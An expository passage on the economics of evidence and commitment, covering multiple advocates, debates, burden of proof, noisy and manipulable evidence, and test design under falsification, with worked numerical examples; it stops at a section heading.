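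The regulator can make inspections credible by committing to give certain firms a limit too strict to operate under unless it has inspected them. If it skipped an inspection, it would save the cost but lose everything it gains from the firm's operation. This works as well as the best fully committed rule that inspects each type of firm either always or never. With full commitment, the regulator can do better by inspecting at random and rewarding firms that prove truthful with a laxer limit. Without that commitment, it would want to tighten the limit after the inspection.

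## What if several advocates each argue their own case?

Suppose a dean has one new post to assign and every department wants it. Each department knows how good its candidate is, and some can prove it. Unlike a judge facing a single advocate, the dean can make the response to one department depend on what the others show. A dean who commits to a rule in advance might exploit this, for example by rewarding a department for an unfavourable admission only when its rivals are weak and the dean loses little by doing so.

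In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that a judge cannot gain from committing in advance in a broad class of problems with several advocates. The theorem assumes finitely many types and decisions, independence between the advocates' types, and normality. Each advocate has evidence only about his or her own type. Lipman said in 2023 that he knew of no other result on commitment with several advocates.

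### What the advocates and the judge want

Advocate i gets uᵢ(a) from decision a if their type is positive and −uᵢ(a) if it is negative. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this simple type dependence. Two types of the same advocate may rank decisions in opposite orders, but they are indifferent between the same decisions and the same lotteries. Type-independent preferences are the special case with no negative types.

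The judge's payoff adds up one term for each advocate:

v(a, t) = u₀(a) + Σᵢ uᵢ(a) wᵢ(tᵢ).

For the dean, uᵢ(a) is 1 if department i gets the post and 0 if not, wᵢ(tᵢ) is the value of giving that department the post, and u₀(a) is 0. The formula also fits an agency that decides whether to build a hospital and charge every resident an equal share of the cost. Here wᵢ(tᵢ) is resident i's benefit minus that share, and residents for whom it is negative are the negative types.

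The formula also covers a judge who must pick one number a to suit several people and who loses kᵢ(a − bᵢ(tᵢ))² for each person i. The judge's payoff is minus the total loss, which expands to −a² Σᵢ kᵢ + Σᵢ 2a kᵢ bᵢ(tᵢ), plus a term that does not depend on a. This has the required form, with uᵢ(a) = a and wᵢ(tᵢ) = 2kᵢbᵢ(tᵢ).

### The theorem

Theorem 1 says that under these assumptions the judge has an optimal committed rule with three properties:

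- The rule involves no randomisation.
- Each advocate is willing to report the truth and show all the evidence, whatever the other advocates' types are and whatever they report and show.
- Some equilibrium without commitment leads to the same decision for every combination of types. In this equilibrium, too, each advocate's strategy is a best reply whatever the other advocates do.

The judge makes the same decisions with and without commitment, but the advocates usually behave differently. Under the committed rule, they reveal everything, including facts the judge may have promised to ignore. In the equilibrium without commitment, they hide unfavourable facts, and the judge allows for that.

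Because of the second property, advocates don't need to know anything about each other, and it doesn't matter whether they speak in turn or all at once. Two more common properties are weaker. One requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest, and the other that it be best on average against any strategy they might use. In their supplement, Ben-Porath and colleagues construct a rule that has both weaker properties but lacks the stronger one. It rewards an advocate for dishonesty when a rival makes a claim that contradicts the rival's own evidence, which an honest rival would never do.

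### One small game for each advocate

Ben-Porath and colleagues construct the equilibrium using a separate auxiliary game between the judge and each advocate. Advocate i makes a claim and shows some evidence, then the judge gives an estimate x of wᵢ(tᵢ) and loses the square of the error. Positive types get x and negative types get −x, so positive types want a high estimate and negative types a low one. When all types are positive, this is the game between the professor and the dean.

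In the real game, the advocates present their evidence as they would in the auxiliary games. The judge forms an estimate xᵢ for each advocate and chooses the decision that maximises u₀(a) + Σᵢ uᵢ(a) xᵢ.

This works because a higher estimate for advocate i never leads to a decision with a lower uᵢ(a). Suppose the judge chooses a when the estimate is xᵢ and a′ when it is x′ᵢ, with all other estimates unchanged. Each decision must be at least as good as the other given the estimates that led to it. Adding these two inequalities gives

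(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′)) ≥ 0.

A positive type therefore wants a high estimate whatever the judge thinks of the other advocates. The other advocates affect how much a higher estimate is worth, but they can't make it harmful. Lipman's rough intuition for the theorem is that this splits the problem into separate one-advocate problems.

### Why the judge cannot do better by committing

The proof is easiest to follow for the dean's post. Let Pᵢ(t) be the chance, under an optimal committed rule, that department i gets the post if its type is t, averaged over its rivals' types. If type t has all the evidence that type s has, then Pᵢ(t) must be at least Pᵢ(s), or t would pass for s. The dean's expected payoff is Σᵢ Σₜ pᵢ(t) Pᵢ(t) wᵢ(t), where pᵢ(t) is the prior probability of t, so the rule affects the payoff only through the chances Pᵢ(t).

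1. Divide each department's types into groups with the same Pᵢ(t). The dean loses nothing by treating all types in a group alike. Suppose two equally likely types of one department each get the post half the time, one when a rival is strong and the other when it is weak, and these cases are also equally likely. If the dean tosses a coin in all four cases instead, every type of both departments still gets the post half the time.
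2. Now consider auxiliary games in which each type may present only what belongs to types in its own group. Any presentation then reveals the group, which is all the dean needs to know to carry out the rule. It may also reveal more.
3. This extra information cannot help. Suppose the dean would do better by giving the post to the department with the highest estimate than by following the rule. As in the proof for aligned games, the dean could then commit to doing so with a very small probability and to following the rule otherwise. A type t that had a strictly better chance than type s under the old rule still has no reason to pass for s. If they had the same chance, they belong to the same group, and t can present anything that s can. So t's estimate is at least as high as s's, and t gains nothing by copying s. The new rule therefore keeps everyone honest and gives the dean more than the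 optimal payoff, which is impossible.
4. Finally, let every type present any evidence it has. A type can copy a presentation from another group only if that group has a lower chance of the post, because otherwise the committed rule would not have kept it honest. By step 3, the rule always gives the post to a department with the highest estimate, so a group with a lower chance cannot have a higher estimate. Copying it does not pay. If a department shows something unexpected, the dean assumes the lowest value consistent with it.

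In the resulting equilibrium, the dean does at least as well as under the optimal rule, and no equilibrium can do better than the optimal rule. If the dean breaks ties in a fixed order, the dean's strategy in this equilibrium involves no lotteries. The strategy is therefore also an optimal committed rule, though it may differ from the one the proof started with.

### Two departments and one post

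Dye's model, in which an advocate can prove either everything or nothing, gives the theorem a concrete form. Suppose the chemistry department's candidate is worth 0 or 10 to the dean, with equal probability. Whatever the value, the department can prove it half the time. Departments without evidence are worth 5 on average. Those with proof of a 0 hide it, so the average value after silence is

(½ × 5 + ¼ × 0) / ¾ = 10/3.

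This is chemistry's cutoff, the estimate the department gets if it shows nothing. The same method works for any finite set of values. It starts with the average value of the types without evidence, then adds types with evidence to the average, from the lowest value up, until the next value is at least as high as the current average.

There is only one such cutoff. If c and a smaller number c′ both qualified, the silent types for c would be those for c′ plus some others worth at most c. Their average would mix c′ with values no higher than c, so it would be below c, a contradiction.

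Now suppose the physics department's candidate is worth 0, 3 or 9, with equal probability, and the department can prove the value three quarters of the time. Departments without evidence are worth 4 on average, and adding those with proof of a 0 brings the average down to 2. Physics therefore proves a 3 or a 9 and hides a 0. The dean gives the post to the department with the higher estimate:

| | Physics silent (estimate 2) | Physics proves 3 | Physics proves 9 |
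|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry silent (estimate 10/3) | Chemistry | Chemistry | Physics |
| Chemistry proves 10 | Chemistry | Chemistry | Chemistry |

Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a favoured-agent rule, where the favoured advocate is the one with the highest cutoff. If no other advocate proves a value above that cutoff, the favoured advocate gets the post and need not prove anything. Otherwise the post goes to whoever proves the highest value. The rule follows from the estimates because the favoured advocate's estimate is always at least the highest cutoff, and a silent rival's estimate is at most that cutoff.

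The dean's expected payoff is

¼ × 10 + ¾ × (¼ × 9 + ¾ × 10/3) = 97/16, or about 6.06.

A dean who saw no evidence would give the post to chemistry and get 5, while a fully informed dean would get 7.

To persuade chemistry to admit a 0, a committed dean would have to give it the post at least three quarters of the time, because it gets the post that often by staying silent. The dean could choose when to withhold the post, but the best time is when physics proves a 9, and a silent chemistry department already loses the post then, so the dean would gain nothing from the admission.

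No other promise helps the dean either. Under any committed rule, a chemistry department with proof of a 0 must get the post at least as often as one without evidence, because it can hide its proof. If we value both kinds at their average, 10/3, we move value from the departments without evidence to those with proof of a 0, which get the post at least as often, so the dean's calculated payoff can't fall. The same holds for physics, with an average of 2. With these adjusted values, the dean can do no better than always choosing the department with the higher value, which yields 97/16, so no committed rule can yield more.

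Chemistry is the favoured department partly because it often has no evidence, so its silence doesn't necessarily mean it is hiding a low value. If it could prove its value with probability q, its cutoff would be 10(1 − q)/(2 − q). At q = 0.8 this is 5/3, less than physics's cutoff of 2, so physics would become the favoured department.

If the dean has several identical posts and each department can have at most one, the posts go to the departments with the highest estimates. The auxiliary games stay the same, so the departments present the same evidence as before. The dean can assign an unwanted chore the same way, by treating exemptions from it as the posts.

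*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) points out that the best rule for a dean who must pay c to check a department's value also has a favoured department. The dean checks the highest claim only if a department other than the favoured one claims a value above a cutoff v*, which solves E[w] = E[max(w, v*)] − c. Like other rules with costly checks, this one requires commitment.

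### When advocates want opposite things

Claims made without evidence become useful when some types are negative. In the hospital example, suppose a resident's net benefit is 7, 1, −1 or −7, with equal probability, and residents can prove it half the time. Supporters have no reason to pose as opponents, and opponents have no reason to pose as supporters, so the agency can believe residents about which side they are on even when they have no proof.

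Supporters without evidence have an average benefit of 4. Supporters who can prove only a benefit of 1 withhold their proof, which lowers the average among those who show none to 3. The agency therefore counts a supporter as 7 with proof and 3 without, and an opponent as −7 or −3. It builds the hospital if the total is positive. One supporter who proves a benefit of 7 outweighs two opponents without proof, although a majority vote would reject the hospital.

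There is also an equilibrium in which the agency ignores unsupported claims. It counts residents who prove nothing as 0, and everyone with evidence shows it. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the judge does at least as well when advocates' claims about which side they are on affect the decision, so the equilibrium that matches the best committed rule is the one in which those claims matter. They do not prove that people will play that equilibrium.

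### What independence and private values do

If the advocates' types are correlated, the judge can use what one advocate shows to interpret another's silence. The following probabilities fit Example S1 in the supplement:

| | Physics worth 2 | Physics worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry worth 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Chemistry worth 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chemistry worth 5 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Physics cannot hide its value. Chemistry can prove a value of 3, but not 1 or 5. If chemistry shows nothing and physics is worth 2, chemistry is almost certainly worth 1, so the dean chooses physics. If chemistry shows nothing and physics is worth 4, chemistry is almost certainly worth 5, so the dean chooses chemistry. If chemistry proves a 3, the dean chooses it only if physics is worth 2.

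A chemistry department worth 3 shows its proof because it believes that physics is worth 2 with probability 3/4. If it knew that physics was worth 4, it would hide the proof. Honesty is still its best strategy, but only because of what it expects physics to be worth.

Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that commitment still has no value in this example, because chemistry departments worth 1 and 5 have the same evidence and both want the post. This is correct if the dean's rule can respond only to evidence. But the two types have different expectations about physics, so a committed dean who also responds to claims can separate them.

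Suppose the dean promises that a chemistry department that admits to being worth 1 will get the post with probability 1/69 when physics is worth 2, and never when physics is worth 4. A chemistry department worth 1 then has a 1 in 70 chance of the post whether it admits this or says nothing, so it is willing to admit it. The other types have no reason to make the claim. With probability 0.01, the post now goes to a physics department worth 4 instead of a chemistry department worth 1, and with the same probability it goes to a chemistry department worth 1 instead of a physics department worth 2. The dean gains 0.01 × 3 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.02 on average. An uncommitted dean would never give the post to a department that had admitted to being worth 1.

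So the theorem's result on commitment, like its result on honesty, requires independence. The main paper also suggests this when it says that a judge facing correlated types will use one advocate's report to help keep another honest.

Private values means that an advocate's payoff does not depend on the other advocates' types. Suppose instead that chemistry wants the post only if physics is weak, and that a strong physics department can prove its strength. If both departments show their evidence, the dean learns everything relevant and gains nothing from commitment. But if a strong physics department hid its proof, chemistry would get a post it did not want by proving its own strength. Chemistry's best strategy therefore depends on what physics does. Similarly, if the judge's payoff were not additive, an advocate might want a high estimate when facing one rival and a low one when facing another.

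### Limits found since 2019

Hancart shows that simple type dependence is needed even when there is only one advocate and every type ranks the decisions in the same order. In a version of his example, an applicant can get a small, medium or large grant. The applicant has no evidence with probability 0.4 and can prove their type with probability 0.6.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
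| Applicant's payoff, no evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Applicant's payoff, has evidence | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Judge's payoff, no evidence | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's payoff, has evidence | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Both types of applicant want more money, but they disagree about lotteries. Applicants without evidence are indifferent between the medium grant and a coin toss between the small and large grants, while applicants with evidence prefer the medium grant. Without commitment, the judge would give a small grant to anyone who showed the evidence, so applicants never gain by showing it. The judge's best option is to give everyone the medium grant, for an expected payoff of 1.54.

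A committed judge can promise the medium grant to applicants who show evidence. Those who stay silent enter a lottery that gives them the large grant with probability 0.7 and the small one otherwise. Applicants with evidence are then willing to show it, and the judge's expected payoff is 0.4 × 4.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.58.

The theorem also assumes that an advocate's type determines exactly which evidence the advocate has. Ben-Porath and colleagues report in their paper on stochastic evidence that commitment can become valuable if two advocates compete for one good and their evidence is partly random. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, finds that commitment can also help a judge who faces a single advocate and can only accept or reject, if the advocate can influence their own type at a cost.

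## What if two advocates dispute the same question?

A claimant and a defendant who disagree about the size of a loss both know something about the same loss, unlike two departments competing for a post, which each have their own candidate for the dean to assess. What one party knows is therefore a clue to what the other knows. The parties' interests are also opposed, since whatever one gains, the other loses. Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this dispute because it assumes that the advocates' types are independent.

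### When rivals reveal everything

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 100, the judge wants the award to equal it, and both parties can prove what it is. The claimant would prove the true loss if the judge were about to award too little, and the defendant would prove it if the judge were about to award too much. Milgrom and Roberts studied such rivalry in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants the judge to know it.

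A single party would also reveal everything here through unravelling, but only if the judge is sceptical enough and knows what the party wants and what it could have shown. Milgrom and Roberts find that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for this knowledge and sophistication. Either way, the judge ends up fully informed, and so gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance.

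Much less proof than this can be enough when the advocates are rivals. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of their claims. They look for inference rules that work even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers' interests conflict, surprisingly little proof is enough.

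In an example from Lipman's lectures, the claimant's lawyer has no evidence, and the defendant's lawyer can prove only that the loss is not equal to one figure of her choice. The claimant's lawyer names a figure, and the defendant's lawyer then shows her evidence and names a figure of her own. The judge awards the first figure unless the evidence refutes it, in which case the judge awards the second.

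If the claimant's lawyer exaggerates, the defendant's lawyer will refute the figure and name 0. She cannot refute the true figure, so the claimant's lawyer does best to name it. The judge can follow this rule without promising to, since the first figure is always true in equilibrium and the judge is free to believe the second if the first is unexpectedly refuted. But the lawyers have to speak in turn, because the defendant's lawyer needs to know which figure to refute.

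Refutation works just as well in the main example of *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), where there are five facts. The example could describe a debate about which of two television channels is better. For each of the five weekdays, an expert has reported which channel was better that day. The reports are independent, and each is equally likely to favour either channel. Both advocates have read all five reports, and the judge wants to pick the channel that was better on most days.

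Suppose A's advocate has to name three days on which channel A was better, and loses if B's advocate produces a report that proves one of them wrong. The judge then always picks the right channel after seeing at most one report. The judge doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because B's advocate would have refuted a false list, so an unrefuted list must be true, and a refuted list means that A's advocate had no true list to offer.

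### One report each

Glazer and Rubinstein are mainly interested in a harder version, in which advocates cannot make unsupported claims. They can only show reports in their own favour, and the judge has time for two reports in total. There are 32 equally likely combinations of reports. If one advocate shows both reports, the best rule gives the wrong answer in 4 of the 32, just as it did for the advocate who could show only two of five supporters. If each advocate shows one report and they do so simultaneously, the minimum is 5. If A's advocate shows a report and B's advocate then replies, it is 3. This rule achieves it:

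| A's advocate shows | B's advocate wins only by replying with | So A's advocate can win if A was better on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday and Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday and Friday |

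Channel A wrongly wins if it was better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. It wrongly loses if it was better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

To see why no rule of this kind makes fewer than three errors, note that any such rule gives A at most five winning sets of days, one for each opening report. A winning set with a single day causes at least five errors. A winning pair causes one, in the case where A was better on those two days only, so three or more pairs cause at least three. The remaining possibilities depend on the ten combinations in which A was better on exactly three days:

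- With two winning pairs, the pairs cover at most six of the ten and the other sets at most three. At least one is missed, which makes three errors.
- With one pair, the rule covers at most seven, which makes at least four errors.
- With no pairs, it covers at most five, which makes at least five errors.

Under this rule, neither Monday nor Wednesday is a winning reply to the other, although all the reports are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this. They also suggest that people treat some replies as stronger than others for no substantive reason. When they asked 58 students whether to answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday or one about Thursday, 69% chose Wednesday. Skipping Wednesday may sound like admitting that Wednesday's report favours the other side.

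A debate is better than hearing one side only if the judge can use a rule as complex as the one in the table. If the rule can only distinguish between two groups of days, one with three days and one with two, the best debate requires B's advocate to reply with a day from the same group, and the judge makes seven errors. The judge makes only four when asking one advocate for two days from the same group.

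### Would the judge follow the rule?

Glazer and Rubinstein state that the optimal rule in the table is also part of an equilibrium in which the judge has not committed to a rule. In this equilibrium, A's advocate shows the first report to which B's advocate has no winning reply, or the first favourable report if there is no such report. B's advocate gives the first winning reply, or the first favourable report if no reply would win. Glazer and Rubinstein work through the main cases in the paper and in an expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, and leave the rest to the reader.

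With only 32 combinations, it is easy to check all of them. Three exchanges leave the judge uncertain:

| A's advocate shows | B's advocate replies | Combinations that lead to this exchange | Of these, A was better on most days in | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 5 | 1 | B |
| Monday | Wednesday | 4 | 3 | A |
| Wednesday | Monday | 3 | 2 | A |

In each case, the rule picks the channel that is more likely to be better. In the other 20 combinations, the judge learns for certain from the exchange which channel was better, and the rule picks that channel. Six other exchanges never occur in the equilibrium. For each of them, the judge is willing to follow the rule under some belief that fits the reports shown. If B's advocate answers Wednesday with Friday, for example, the judge can believe that A was better on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

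So committing to this rule gains the judge nothing over the best equilibrium. As with the television guest, this result depends on how people choose when their choice makes no difference to them. Suppose A was better only on Wednesday and Thursday. B's advocate would lose with any reply and shows Monday, which is also the reply in two cases where A deserves to win. If the advocate showed Friday instead, the judge would know that A was better on only two days and would want to break the rule.

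In another, simpler equilibrium, A's advocate shows the first day on which A was better, and B's advocate replies with the next day on which B was better, or with B's first day if there isn't a later one. The judge counts the days on which each channel must have been better, given these strategies, and decides ties in favour of A. Channel A then wins whenever it was better on Monday, and the judge makes seven errors. A judge in this equilibrium would gain from announcing the optimal rule.

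Glazer and Rubinstein establish credibility for one optimal rule in this example. They do not prove that it holds for debates in general.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

So far, both advocates have known all the facts. In Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994), an arbitrator sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff, and either party may lack information. Unravelling then fails, as it does in Dye's model. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium of Shin's game in which each party reports only the evidence that helps its case.

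Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2011), in *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence*, analyse a related game in which each party either knows the truth and can prove it or knows nothing. Suppose losses are evenly spread between 0 and 100, the claimant has proof with probability c, and the defendant has proof with probability d, independently of each other. The judge wants to minimise the average squared error and awards y if neither party shows anything. The claimant therefore shows proof only of losses above y, and the defendant only of losses below y. After silence, the judge's best award satisfies

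(1 − d) y² = (1 − c) (100 − y)².

If both parties have proof equally often, y is 50. If the claimant has proof with probability 0.96 and the defendant with probability 0.36, y is 20. In the second case, the burden of proof falls mainly on the claimant because the claimant's silence is more suspicious.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof effectively. In the example with c = 0.96 and d = 0.36, an arbitrator who discovered the loss with the average probability, 0.66, and otherwise awarded 50 would have an average squared error of 283, compared with 85 after hearing the two parties. If both parties and the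 arbitrator had proof with probability one half, the error would be 417 under either procedure, so in this example the advantage comes entirely from the difference between the parties.

Could the judge do better by announcing a different award for silence and sticking to it? For any announced y, the average squared error is

[(1 − d) y³ + (1 − c) (100 − y)³] / 300.

It is lowest where (1 − d) y² = (1 − c)(100 − y)², which is also the equilibrium condition. A small change in y affects who speaks only if the loss is very close to y, and in that case the judge makes almost no error. The uncommitted judge therefore already places the burden of proof where a committed judge would. Emons and Fluet (2019), in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, credit Bhattacharya and Mukherjee with establishing this result for opposed parties more generally.

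### When presenting evidence is costly

Emons and Fluet show that the result can fail if parties have to pay to present their evidence, for example by hiring an expert witness. Suppose both parties always have proof, but presenting it costs a party 10, in the same units as the award. If the judge awards 50 after silence, the defendant proves losses below 40 and the claimant proves losses above 60. Neither finds it worthwhile to prove a loss between 40 and 60. If losses are evenly spread, the average squared error is 6.7.

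If the judge commits to awarding 100 after silence, the defendant proves every loss below 90, and the average squared error falls to 3.3. The judge would like to break this promise, because silence now means the loss is between 90 and 100, and 95 would be a better award.

Unlike in the game without costs, the judge makes a sizeable error at the edges of the silent range, so it matters where this range lies. It matters even more if some losses are much more likely than others. In one of Emons and Fluet's examples, most losses are near the middle of the scale. Committing to award 100 after silence then reduces the average squared error from about 15 to about 0.1, because only extreme and very rare losses remain unproved.

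A judge who cannot commit to an award may still be able to refuse to hear one of the parties, which forces the other to prove its case. Refusing moves the silent range away from the most likely losses but also makes it longer. When losses are concentrated even more tightly around the middle, refusing lowers the average squared error from 2.8 to 2.0 if reporting costs are 5, but raises it from 19 to 30 if they are 10.

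A judge who can choose the advocates in advance may not want opponents. Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017), in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, find that opposed experts are best only if one is likely to be informed when the other is. Suppose reports are free and each expert has proof half the time. Two opposed experts give an average squared error of 417, regardless of how closely their knowledge is related. Two experts who both want a low award give an error of 370 if they have proof independently, but 572 if they always have it at the same time. The error is lower with independence because the judge has two chances to learn about the losses these experts are willing to reveal.

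### Using one side's evidence to discipline the other

A committed judge can make promises about more than the award after silence. Suppose again that reports are free, each party independently has proof half the time, and the award is 50 if both stay silent. A defendant with proof that the loss is 90 hides it. Half the time, the claimant has the same proof and the award is 90. Otherwise it is 50, so the defendant pays 70 on average.

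Suppose the judge promises an award of 70 if the defendant proves that the loss is 90, whatever the claimant shows. A defendant who cares only about the average award is willing to show the proof. The judge's squared error is then always 20² = 400. If the defendant hid the proof, the squared error would be 40² = 1,600 half the time, or 800 on average. The claimant still has a reason to show proof of a loss of 90, because the defendant may not have any.

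The judge can extend the offer to every loss x above y by awarding cx + (1 − c)y when the defendant proves the loss, and can make a similar offer to claimants who prove losses below y. These offers reduce the average squared error by the fraction cd. If c and d are both one half, the error falls from 417 to 312.5. An uncommitted judge could not make such offers, because after seeing proof of a loss of 90, the judge would want to award 90.

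The offer works because the two parties may have evidence of the same fact. Hiding the proof is a gamble for the defendant, and the judge offers its average outcome as a certainty. If the claimant never had proof, c would be 0 and the defendant would admit nothing unless the judge offered y itself. The defendant also has to decide before learning what the claimant has, since a defendant who knew that the claimant had no proof would stay silent.

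Emons and Fluet say that Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's result extends the one-advocate theorems to several advocates. The example shows that the extension holds for the award after silence but not for every rule the judge might adopt. There appears to be no general theorem on when a judge gains from committing if the advocates know about the same facts.

Comparing two accounts can also help a judge who has no commitment power. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) models two experts who choose what to find out and then give advice they cannot prove. The experts cannot commit to honesty, but the decision-maker can check each one's advice against the other's. In one equilibrium, an expert does as well as if he could commit to telling the truth.

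## Does commitment help when evidence is gathered, noisy or faked?

The theorems on evidence games treat the advocates' evidence as settled before the judge announces anything. They don't cover experts who choose what to find out, or advocates who respond to a rule by doctoring their records. Such cases break one or more of these assumptions:

- **The advocate's type determines exactly what the advocate can show.** This fails when evidence is noisy. A lawyer who calls a witness may know more than the judge about what the witness will say, but usually can't be sure.
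- **Showing a true fact costs nothing, and showing a false one is impossible.** This fails when advocates can fake evidence at a cost.
- **The prior probability p(t) of each type does not depend on the rule.** This fails when advocates decide how much to investigate, or how to behave, after hearing the rule.

### Noisy evidence

Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, argues that earlier models implicitly assume perfectly accurate evidence, because they describe evidence as a set of messages that only some types can send. The finding that commitment has no value no longer holds when the evidence is imperfect. In one of Silva's examples, a planner gains from commitment when facing a suspected arsonist who expects a trial on unreliable forensic evidence.

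Ben-Porath and colleagues give a simpler example in their paper on stochastic evidence. An employer wants to pay a worker exactly what the worker produces, and the employer's loss is the square of any error in the payment. The worker produces either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and knows which. The worker then names one referee, who gives a score. No referee is biased in the worker's favour, but some are more erratic than others, so a worker who produces t can choose any lottery over scores whose average is at most t. For example, a worker who produces 1 could name a referee who will certainly give a 1, or one who gives a 2 half the time and a 0 otherwise.

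In one equilibrium without commitment, workers who produce 2 are certain to get a score of 2, and the others choose the erratic referee. Two thirds of the workers with a score of 2 produce 2, so the employer pays 5/3 for that score. The employer pays 1 for any other score. The average squared error is 1/6.

The employer can eliminate the error by committing to pay the score if it is 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise. A worker who chooses the erratic referee then earns 1 on average, no more than a guaranteed score of 1 would earn, so workers have no reason to gamble. Without commitment, the employer would never pay 0, because even the worst worker produces 1. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that no equilibrium without commitment gets every wage right.

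A promise would help even without the threat to pay 0. In the equilibrium above, workers who produce 1 earn 5/3 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 4/3. If the employer promised 4/3 to anyone who admitted to producing 1, they would be willing to admit it. The employer would then overpay them by 1/3 every time, instead of by 2/3 half the time, and the average squared error would fall to 1/9. But the promise would have to be binding, because the employer would rather pay 1 after the admission.

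Neither promise helps if the wage is fixed and the employer can only hire or reject. Suppose the wage is 1.5. An uncommitted employer hires workers with a score of 2, since they produce 5/3 on average, and so hires all the good workers and half of those who produce only 1. A committed employer would still have to hire half of the workers who produce 1 to get them to admit it.

The difference lies in how the judge feels about gambles. For a single advocate with type-independent preferences, Ben-Porath and colleagues' earlier theorem allowed the judge's payoff to be u₀(a) + u(a) w(t). Their theorem for noisy evidence requires

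v(a, t) = u(a) w(t) + k(t),

with no term that depends on the decision alone. If an advocate is indifferent between two lotteries over decisions, this formula makes the judge indifferent too, so the game is aligned. Squared-error loss doesn't fit, because it includes the term −a², which makes the judge dislike variation in the advocate's reward. With deterministic evidence and no lotteries in the rule, there was no such variation. When there are only two decisions, the judge's payoff always fits the formula.

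Noise alone cannot make commitment valuable to the judge in a finite game where the judge either accepts or rejects and a single advocate cares only about being accepted. This limits how widely Silva's conclusion applies.

### Reacting less than the data deserve

When advocates can fake evidence, how much they fake depends on how much the judge relies on it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study decisions based on data that people can manipulate. Borrowers, for example, open and close accounts or adjust their balances to improve their credit scores, and sellers post fake reviews to get their products highlighted. The data become less informative the more strongly decisions depend on them, so Frankel and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should commit to underusing the data.

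A linear example shows why. A lender wants its rating y to match an applicant's quality θ, and loses the square of the error. It sees a figure x and sets y = bx plus a constant. The applicant can inflate x by e at a cost of e²/(2g), where g is the applicant's skill at gaming the system, and this raises the rating by be. The best choice is e = bg, so the lender sees

x = θ + bg.

If everyone had the same g, the lender could subtract bg and recover θ exactly. Suppose instead that θ and g are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 2. With the best constant, the lender's expected loss is

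L(b) = (1 − b)² + 2b⁴.

The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second from mistaking skill at gaming for quality.

An uncommitted lender takes the applicants' behaviour as given and applies Bayes' rule, which puts a weight of 1/(1 + 2b²) on the data. In equilibrium that weight must equal the b that applicants expected, so b is about 0.59 and the loss is about 0.41. A committed lender chooses b to minimise L(b), which requires 1 − b = 4b³, so b is 1/2 and the loss is 0.375.

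The committed lender will be tempted to break the promise. Once applicants have adapted to a weight of 1/2, they inflate their figures less, so the weight under Bayes' rule would be 2/3. But if applicants expected the lender to break the promise, they would inflate their figures more, and the weight would end up at 0.59 again.

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.59 does almost no harm with the current data, because 0.59 is the best weight for those data. It also makes every applicant inflate less, which improves the data.

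### Stricter standards with some leniency

Faking can make commitment valuable even if the judge can only accept or reject. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a test whose inputs an agent can secretly falsify at a cost. The best test for the judge sets a stricter standard than the one the judge cares about, and sometimes passes agents who fall short of it so that they don't falsify their inputs to reach it.

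Suppose products have true safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants to approve those with at least 50. A manufacturer can fake a higher score, and each added point costs 1/60 of what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 50, every product gets through, because even faking all 50 points costs less than approval is worth. If the pass mark is 100, products with true scores above 40 get through. All safe products are approved, most of them after some faking, but so are the unsafe ones between 40 and 50, which make up 10% of all products.

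The regulator can avoid most of these errors by approving, at random, a small share of the products whose manufacturers honestly report a score between 40 and 50. The manufacturer of a product with a true score of 46 would have to fake 54 points to reach 100, at a cost of 0.9 of the value of approval. Faking would gain it only the remaining 0.1, so a 10% chance of approval is enough to keep it honest. The regulator can approve a score t in this range with probability (t − 40)/60. This probability averages 1/12, so unsafe approvals fall from 10% of all products to about 0.8%.

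An uncommitted regulator would not approve a product it knew to be unsafe, and could not get the error below 10%. But it may be possible to build the leniency into the test. Suppose a laboratory applies the rule above and reports only whether each product passed. About 98% of the products that pass are safe and all those that fail are unsafe, so the regulator is willing to follow the results without committing to do so in advance. Someone still has to commit to the test.

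In an earlier version, Perez and Skreta find that an optimal test gives the receiver at least half of the payoff from full information.

In both examples, the advocate cares about the cost of faking as well as the decision. A manufacturer can therefore be indifferent between faking evidence to guarantee approval and being honest with a small chance of approval, although the regulator greatly prefers the second. This is why the argument for the two-decision case no longer works.

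### Getting an advocate to investigate

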